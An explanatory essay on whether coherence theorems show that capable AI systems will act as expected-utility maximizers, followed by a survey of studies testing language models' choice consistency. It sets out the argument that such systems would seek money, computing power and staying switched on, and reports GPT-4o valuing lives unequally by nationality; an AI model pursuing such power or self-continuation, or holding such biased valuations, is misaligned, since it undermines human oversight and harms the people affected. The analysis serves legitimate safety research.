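Some researchers have used utility theory to predict how future AI systems will behave. They argue that any very capable system will act as if it maximized expected utility, and that such a system is likely to be dangerous. Critics reply that this prediction is vacuous because every possible system maximizes the expected utility of something. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023), uses the example of nuclear weapons to explain why predictions are needed this early. The world had about 64,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, although nobody properly understood what using them might do.

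### From exploitation to utility

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) gives a similar example with pizza. Someone prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accept an onion slice in exchange, and finally a mushroom slice. They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect and worse in none.

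Trading at inconsistent exchange rates can be just as wasteful. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. No fixed exchange rate explains these trades, because an orange would have to be worth at least 4 apples in the first and at most 2 in the second.

Yudkowsky uses a switch to exploit people who violate the independence condition of expected utility theory. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss in which heads wins nothing. Before the toss, such a person will pay a penny to move the switch from the $1 million prize to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they will pay another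 penny to move it back.

People use the name "coherence theorem" for results that they take to show that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. A system that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes follow dominated strategies.
2. A very capable system will avoid these, or at least any that people are clever enough to notice.
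3. So it will look to people like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Such maximizers are dangerous, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, and a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He also describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and leaves the proofs to others.

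### A utility function for every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that the third step tells us nothing. A policy is a rule that gives the action a system takes after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. For any policy, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

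For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to each step at which an agent acts as the policy prescribes, and less to any step at which it does not. The policy maximizes this function, so every policy maximizes some utility function, even the policy of a robot that only twitches.

This construction works for choices over time the way tagging each option with its menu worked for Croft's snacks, because no history happens twice. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions three times in a row. It could face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Knowing that the robot maximizes some function of histories and actions rules out none of them.

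The utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern has content, but Shah points out that most of its axioms concern lotteries. If every action has a known result, only transitivity remains. An observer who sees the system produce one history can satisfy transitivity by ranking that history above all others.

Nobody could exploit the twitching robot, yet it doesn't seem to have a goal. It could even be intelligent, if part of it predicted the future accurately without affecting what it did. A slightly wrong utility function doesn't have to be disastrous either. If a function of histories mistakenly assigns a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the only harm is a stubbed toe. Shah concludes that the danger comes from goals, and that coherence alone does not imply them. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the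 theorems.

### The traveller who goes in a circle

Suppose a system starts in San Francisco with $1,000, and pays $50 for each ride to San Jose, to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. Whether it has lost anything depends on what it cares about:

| What the system cares about | If it stays | If it travels | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its city and its money | San Francisco, $1,000 | San Francisco, $850 | It has lost $150 |
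| The journey as well | No journey, $1,000 | A round trip, $850 | It has bought a trip for $150 |

The record of rides is the same in both cases. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose, for whom travelling in a circle makes sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it exploited a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home.

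An observer could offer the system $150 to stay at home. If it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, it should accept. But if its utility can depend on the whole history, accepting and refusing each fit some utility function. The offer is a test only if the observer decides beforehand what may count as part of the outcome. John Broome would let the journey count if caring about it can be rational, but applying his rule here requires deciding what it is rational for a machine to care about.

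### Limiting what utility can depend on

The obvious restriction is to let utility depend only on the final outcome. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) studies a system whose actions have known results and which values only the state of the world at some final time. Such a system can fail to maximize utility. Suppose a robot can finish at a door, a window or a desk. From one room it can reach the door or the window, from another the window or the desk, and from a third the desk or the door. As with Croft's choices between pairs of snacks, two of the eight possible policies are cycles, which no ranking without ties can fit. If the robot's utility can also depend on the room it started in, each of the eight policies fits some ranking without ties.

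Watching the robot once would not reveal a cycle, because it makes only one of the three choices. In a later exchange, Shah granted that maximization is not vacuous when we know what a system would do in other circumstances. That knowledge is necessary here but not enough, because a policy covers every circumstance and Shah's construction fits every policy. To find a cycle, we must also count the same finishing place as the same outcome, whichever room the robot came from.

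Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that an agent that cares only about states of the world could not have many ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment might not show whether this had happened, because records could be lost or forged. Shah's example was a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

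Ngo also pointed out that exact states never recur. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip. Anyone who wants to find a cycle must ignore such differences, and the axioms don't determine which ones to ignore. One could ignore differences that no one designing or selecting AI systems would care about. Designers are unlikely to care which of two random sequences of twitches a robot performs, so both would count as the same outcome. This gives the hypothesis some content, though it comes from facts about designers.

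Another approach is to assume that the system benefits from having more of certain resources. Alice's trades are a mistake only if she likes apples. Local nonsatiation plays the same role in a GARP test. The assumption is often reasonable for a particular system. For example, a biologist can predict how a bacterium with limited energy should spend it when looking for food, and the prediction can be wrong. Shah does not object to this, because he disputes the claim that we can predict how a system will behave from its intelligence alone.

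### Whether simplicity can pick out the goals

Shah allows that a system containing an explicit utility function will probably pursue goals, because a function that someone has written down must be fairly simple. In 2019, Ronny Fernandez proposed a related idea: a system is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximizer. A program that predicts the twitching robot need only print "twitch" over and over. Adding a model of the world and a utility function that rewards each twitch would make the program longer but no more accurate. By contrast, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to ask what would help it win.

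Fernandez also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to a person if treating it as having goals is that person's most efficient way to predict it. Shah replied that many people treat their laptops as if they had goals because they don't know how laptops work, but these people have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. The version about short programs avoids this problem, since it depends very little on the observer. But finding the shortest program would require knowing a great deal about the system's behaviour, which is what the original argument was supposed to predict.

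Simplicity is even less help in finding out what the goals are. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a result about this in 2018. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so that the policy is p(R). An observer sees only the policy. A chess player who always loses may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. At least three pairs fit any policy whatever:

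| Planner | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Always maximizes reward | 1 for each action in the policy, 0 for anything else |
| Always minimizes reward | −1 for each action in the policy, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

None of these pairs is much more complicated than the policy itself, so a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. A realistic account of a person's desires and mistakes would probably be more complicated than all three. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that learning people's preferences from their behaviour requires assumptions about how people go wrong, and that these assumptions cannot come from the behaviour itself. This goes further than Shah's construction, which assumes that the system is maximizing something.

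### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that every sequence of behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence can still make a difference. Pressure to be coherent could make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. A system that looks coherent from outside may also be in conflict inside. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying sitting there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off once the argument is over.

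Grace's more realistic example is a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the bot was trying to get its user a good membership and save money, and weighed the two goals differently each time, both the bot and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, and a more consistent competitor might replace it.

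Grace thinks such changes will usually make a system pursue its existing goals more effectively. If a system will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. Similarly, a car whose drivers keep swapping and heading for different places will get further if one of them takes over. But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards such changes is. People still give inconsistent answers about the $1 million and $5 million gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

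Ngo answered that Grace had not explained what the internal preferences are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in many circumstances. This again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when the points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die of too much damage, but a doctor designing an artificial liver would learn nothing from trying to maximize its health points.

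This is a serious problem for claims about what a system will do to itself. It matters less for the gym example, because the user pays an extra dollar for a worse membership whatever is going on inside the bot, and can see that the bot needs fixing. The pressure to fix it then comes from the user's preferences, which are much easier to find out.

Shah replied that Grace's argument works for a system that already cares about something reasonably simple. He had denied that a system must care about anything just because it is intelligent. Grace agreed that the pressure probably disappears for systems with no goals. So the two disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither thinks the theorems show where a system's first goals would come from.

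### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied the first step of the argument, that there are theorems showing that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. *AI prediction case study 5* credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that other agents or the environment can exploit anyone who does not maximize expected utility. But their theorem shows only that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, and it is not about exploitation. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thinks is the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

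Thornley's main objection is to completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them choose the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

An agent with such a gap could lose money by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. It can avoid this by never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming.

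Yudkowsky replied that he would swap the items in whichever direction led to a loss, since an agent with no preference between them would not object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would object to the second swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on such exploitation arguments, thinks the agent has no reason to refuse it, because an option that is no longer available should not affect the choice. Thornley answered that Gustafsson's objection concerns what is rational, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction, and an AI system might follow the rule whether or not it is rational.

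Shah, too, thought Thornley had gone too far and replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between situations, and no cycle of switches makes it pay overall. If it would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand money to go from the third back to the first. This is a real result about avoiding losses, but it assumes a price for every switch, which rules out gaps in the agent's preferences.

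An economist could easily mistake a gap in an agent's preferences for inconsistency. Suppose the agent picks the egg over the album, later swaps the egg for the album, and then refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If every choice reveals a preference, the egg is at least as good as the album, and the album is at least as good as the egg and a dollar. If the agent likes money, these preferences violate GARP. Yet nobody has taken anything from the agent, and it has never ended up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

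Thornley's rule can also make an agent look more like a maximizer over time. Each option the agent turns down limits what it can accept later, and after enough refusals it may act as if it had a complete ranking. Thornley accepts this, but thinks it could take a very long time or never happen.

### When maximizers accept something worse

If Thornley is right, agents can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) argues that maximizing does not always prevent dominated choices either. The post concerns Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which make it possible to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

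Imagine a lottery that could draw any whole number, with no number likelier than another. Each number must have a probability of zero, since with any higher probability, enough of them would add up to more than 1. One ticket is worth 1 unit of utility whatever the number is. Another is worth 1 + 1/n if the number is n, so it is better in every possible case. Its expected utility is nevertheless the same:

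1. Take any number N. The chance that the lottery draws one of the first N numbers is zero, so those cases add nothing.
2. In all the other cases, the second ticket is better by less than 1/N.
3. So its advantage in expected utility is less than 1/N for every N, and must be zero.

An expected utility maximizer is therefore indifferent and might take the worse ticket. The post shows that Savage's axioms always lead to cases like this when there are infinitely many states that can be numbered this way. For larger infinities, the proof needs an additional axiom of set theory. The conference paper *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) presents the same failure. Peter Wakker found related violations in 1993.

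Standard probability theory excludes the lottery by requiring that the probabilities of separate events add up even when there are infinitely many of them, and a list of zeros never adds up to 1. Some sets of states then have no defined probability, whereas Savage wanted every set of states to have one. A reader of the post preferred to accept this drawback, as most mathematicians do.

The result is a good reply to the claim that Savage's axioms guarantee sensible choices in all circumstances, but its relevance to real machines is doubtful. If tickets can be worth only finitely many amounts, as in a computer with limited memory, there is a smallest possible improvement, so an improvement in every state raises expected utility. The paper treats the consequences for AI as speculative and does not show how anyone could exploit the indifference.

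### Where economics and AI part ways

In both economics and AI, whether utility maximization is vacuous depends on which outcomes count as the same. The dispute between Grace and Ngo repeats the one among economists about whether preferences are choices or states of mind.

Economists have usually decided which goods to study before they run a GARP test, and they have prices and purchases to compare. The general argument about AI starts without a list of options or a record of choices, so its conclusion can't be wrong until someone adds both. This makes it more vulnerable to the charge of vacuity than consumer theory is.

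AI systems could be easier to test than shoppers. An engineer can restore a system to an earlier state and offer it a different menu, so a change in tastes cannot explain inconsistent choices. The engineer still has to decide whether an option on the new menu is the same as one on the old menu.

Passing the test also matters differently in the two cases. An economist uses it to find out whether a shopper has a consistent ranking, but someone worried about AI needs to know what the ranking is. Andrews notes that a model could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility and still have terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function. Its utility function could also be harmless. Suppose one trading program maximizes only profit. A second program gets a utility of 1 for copying the first when the trade is legal and for doing nothing when it isn't, and 0 otherwise. The second program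 maximizes utility as strictly as the first and makes the same legal trades, but no illegal ones.

The second program's utility depends on its actions, as the twitching robot's does, but the program is useful. Limits like this need not make a system weak. Chess programs consider only legal moves, so they never try to win by tampering with the computer, and they still beat every human player. A training method called MONA partly applies such a limit by rewarding a system for the immediate result of each action and for an overseer's approval of it, and ignoring later rewards.

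Whether developers will build such systems is a practical question. Training one program to make profits and another to copy its legal trades might cost twice as much as training the first alone, and the first could do harm before the second was ready. Rewarding results is also easier than judging actions, since a firm knows its profits every day but may wait years for a court to rule on whether a trade was legal. Companies racing to build more powerful systems may not want the extra expense and delay. Anyone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous can argue from these pressures, and evidence about training and competition could show that the argument is wrong.

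## Testing the choices of language models

A language model can answer thousands of choice problems cheaply, so economists can test one far more thoroughly than they can test a shopper. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, one of the first models behind ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods at random prices. Each run had 25 budgets, and they did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods: payoffs in two possible outcomes; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes.

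Between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs passed GARP. This was a demanding test by Bronars's standard, because 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random failed it. Chen and colleagues then changed how the prompt presented the budgets. The original wording gave prices as "1 point = X units", and a second version gave the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit". A third listed 11 bundles from each budget line and asked for the best. The average CCEI, which is 1 for consistent choices, fell sharply:

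| Goods | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, list of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky payoffs | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The changes also made people less consistent, but not by as much. Treating a reworded good as a different option would not make GPT-3.5's choices consistent, because all 25 choices in a run used the same wording and still conflicted with one another.

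GPT-3.5 may also have scored highly just by dividing its points in proportion to how much of each good a point bought, which the original prompt displayed. If one point bought three units of the first good or one unit of the second, the split would be 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. This rule maximizes √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods, so it would produce almost perfect scores. It would also produce the same apparent tastes for tomatoes as for a stranger's income. When Chen and colleagues estimated utility functions from the original runs, all four came out close to √a + √b. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 worked this way, but they make it hard to read the scores as evidence of four separate sets of preferences.

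### Personas and stable tastes

Chen and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to answer as, for example, an elderly decision maker or one with a college education. These labels made no difference to its scores. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) compared plain GPT with versions that played specialists, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist. According to Andrews, the specialist roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

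Roles complicate the assumption of stable tastes. If a model answers one question as a biotechnologist and the next as an economist, each role may have fixed tastes while the combined choices conflict, just as the combined purchases of two consistent shoppers can look inconsistent. Andrews therefore suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it. The tester has to choose the roles beforehand, because explaining each conflict afterward as a change of role amounts to giving the model new tastes for every choice, and then no answers could show it to be inconsistent.

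### Ranking states of the world

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put the options in both orders and recorded how often each won. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

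P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x should win 84% of the time. Because the formula allows for noise, a few cycles don't refute it. The test is how accurately the fitted numbers predict the model's choices.

Accuracy rose with model size. Cycles among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models, whereas deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce them 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

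However, a very rough ranking is enough to keep cycles below 1%. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, always prefers the higher grade, and tosses a coin between outcomes of the same grade. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they all share a grade. That happens about 4% of the time, and a quarter of those cases are cycles, which makes the total just under 1%. The result shows that the largest models distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably, but they could still be inconsistent about smaller differences.

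Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for inconsistencies of that kind. They turned outcomes from the same collection into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a very deep one to a very mild one. One AI model wrote the ladders, and another helped to check them, which left 100. Ajayi and colleagues compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the rungs improve, a consistent model should choose them over a given statement at least as often as before:

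p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

On average, only 59.5% of these seven-point curves never fell. When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so disagreement about which rungs were better can't explain many of the falls. A model might therefore prefer a mild recession to a deep one and the deep one to some other event, but prefer that event to the mild recession.

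The criterion is strict, since a single lost comparison out of 20 can make a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues also found that curves that never change direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in the results on average. This resembles the human GARP results, where most people fail but by small amounts. The choices are still inconsistent, but probably less so than the 59.5% figure makes them look.

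The criterion can also be too easy. If a model prefers every rung to a terrible event, the curve is flat and passes automatically, much as shoppers pass GARP when one budget lies wholly inside another. Ajayi and colleagues also report how many curves show a statistically significant trend across the rungs:

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
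| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, without reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |

"With reasoning" means the model generated intermediate text before answering. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant trend. GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored nearly as high, and most of its curves had a significant trend, so its score is stronger evidence of consistency.

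Ajayi and colleagues found that scores did not rise steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5% to 70.7%. They also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, but the evidence is weak because only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

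### Gambles and portfolios

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four axioms that together imply expected utility:

- For completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders. A model failed if its choice changed or it said the options were incomparable.
- For transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options, some of them moral choices such as lying to save a life.
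- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch only once.
- For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked that the choice stayed the same.

Models that reasoned first complied with the axioms more often than models that answered at once. But the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximize money. One question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first gamble is plainly better, so a correct answer shows that the model can follow the instruction and compare two numbers, but reveals little about how it would choose without being given a goal.

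Tak and colleagues also had models choose between two urns, with a prize for drawing a red ball. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had an unknown mixture. Most models nearly always chose the urn with the known mixture. People often do the same because they dislike unknown odds, a preference that expected utility theory doesn't allow. Yet this choice would also maximize expected utility for a model that assigned a probability below one half to drawing red from the other urn. To rule that out, the experimenters would also have to offer a prize for drawing black.

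Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They required twelve models to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. A model gives every possible token a score u, and the odds of answering A instead of B are

P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ),

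where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the answers are. Buchanan and Foster show that this is mathematically identical to a standard economic model in which people maximize utility plus a random disturbance. For models whose developers have published the weights, researchers can read the scores directly instead of inferring them from choices.

The identity alone doesn't limit behaviour, because it only restates how a language model picks a token. The scores can change with every prompt, so any pattern of choices fits, just as Shah can find a utility function for any policy. Buchanan and Foster recognize this and test whether the scores stay the same when only irrelevant features change. The models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one with a lower return and a higher risk. They did worse when an investment moved to another place in the list,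 or when a third, plainly inferior investment was added.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the third investment lowers u_A − u_B by 1. If the difference was originally 2, the odds in favour of A fall from about 7 to 1 to just under 3 to 1, and A remains the more likely choice. If it was originally only 0.2, B becomes the more likely choice. A test that recorded only the more likely choice would miss the change in the first case, even though u_A − u_B fell by the same amount in both.

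### Which differences count

These studies differ in how they treat models whose answers depend on the order of the options. Tak and colleagues count this as a failure of completeness, while Buchanan and Foster count it as a failure to value identical options equally. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent between all the options, and a constant utility function would fit its choices. Their separate measure of decisiveness would still reveal the problem, because this model would score very low.

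Andrews proposes describing each problem in several ways and counting any conflict between the answers as a violation. This rule assumes that wording is not part of the option. That is reasonable if the descriptions state the same facts, because the person relying on the model has no reason to want a different investment just because the order of the list has changed. But a new description can also convey information, as the snails did for the diner choosing between salmon and steak. The tester has to check for this before seeing the answers.

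Even a simple question can leave it unclear what the options are. Tak and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether it preferred $20 or $30. Its reasoning text went back and forth over whether a system that can't receive money could prefer either, and ended with "Indifferent", but its answer was $30. The model may have been choosing between two sums of money, or between two replies to a user who probably expected the larger number.

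### Consistency as a training signal

Developers usually train models with correct answers or human ratings, which are expensive to collect. Andrews points out that a consistency test doesn't require either. A computer can generate choice problems, give them to the model, and calculate how far the responses are from satisfying an axiom. Developers can report the result as a score or use it as a penalty in training. For budget choices the penalty is 1 − CCEI, and for choices under uncertainty it is a similar index based on Echenique and Saito's axiom.

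A third penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to rain and 50% to dry weather. Betting at those probabilities would mean paying 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if it stays dry. Exactly one of the bets wins, so a bookmaker who sells both gains 0.10 whatever the weather. The penalty is this guaranteed gain divided by the total stake of 2 (1 for each bet), or 0.05. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when the model's probabilities could all come from one probability distribution.

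Afriat's theorem works in both directions, which is central to the proposal. A benchmark that looks only for cycles of three will miss a cycle of four, but if a model's purchases pass GARP, some utility function fits them, and no further test of the same purchases could show otherwise. Developers can therefore train for consistency without deciding what the model's utility function should be.

For this to work, a CCEI of 1 has to mean that the choices pass GARP. Andrews's proof that independent random prices guarantee this works by ruling out ties, in which another bundle costs exactly what the model spent:

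1. Suppose the model bought (1, 2) on one budget and has 5 to spend on another. A tie requires prices with p₁ + 2p₂ = 5. These lie on a line in the plane of possible prices, and a random draw has no chance of landing exactly on it.
2. Without ties, every link in a cycle that violates GARP is strict, because each bundle cost less than the model spent when it chose the bundle before it.
3. Find the link with the smallest proportional saving. If the other bundle cost 98% of what the model spent, the cycle survives any cut in the budgets of less than 2%. The CCEI is then at most 0.98, so it can't be 1.

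In practice, prompts show rounded prices, which makes ties possible again, though usually unlikely. If earlier budgets appear in the same conversation, they may also affect the model's next choice, but the proof requires each choice to depend only on its own budget. Andrews suggests having a second model use earlier answers to search for difficult problems, but prices chosen that way would no longer be independent, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

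Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty may disrupt training in unexpected ways, that developers must decide how much weight to give it, and that the CCEI is an unreliable measure. Simple habits such as splitting the budget equally would also bring the penalty to zero, even if the purchases were foolish. Andrews accepts that developers need other training signals, and these would have to discourage such habits.

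Aguiar and Kashaev put the theory into the training data instead. They trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers and doesn't converse, on 50,000 simulated shoppers. A program created each shopper by drawing a random purchase for each of 50 budgets and redrawing any that would violate GARP, so nobody had to choose a utility function. After this training, Chronos-2 made better forecasts of real people's choices when given each person's first 35 choices. The method encourages forecasts that look like consistent demand but doesn't require them to pass GARP, which is appropriate because most of the real people failed it.

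### What a high score is worth

A high score on a demanding test shows that some fixed utility function nearly fits the model's answers to questions of that kind, when they are worded that way and the model is given that role. The score can help predict the model's other answers, but it is less useful for ranking models that faced different budgets. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* shows that two sets of budgets can be equally hard for random choosers and still give different scores to an agent with the same unstable tastes.

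The score also doesn't show whether the utility function is good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Applying that exchange rate with perfect consistency would not make a model any fairer. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models avoided risk, though to different degrees, and that further training could give one model whatever degree of risk aversion they chose. A bank and a pensioner might want different degrees of risk aversion, and consistency can't determine which is right.

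Most of these tests use short hypothetical questions, so they are only indirect evidence of what a model would do with real money or a long task. Mazeika and colleagues came slightly closer to those conditions by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.
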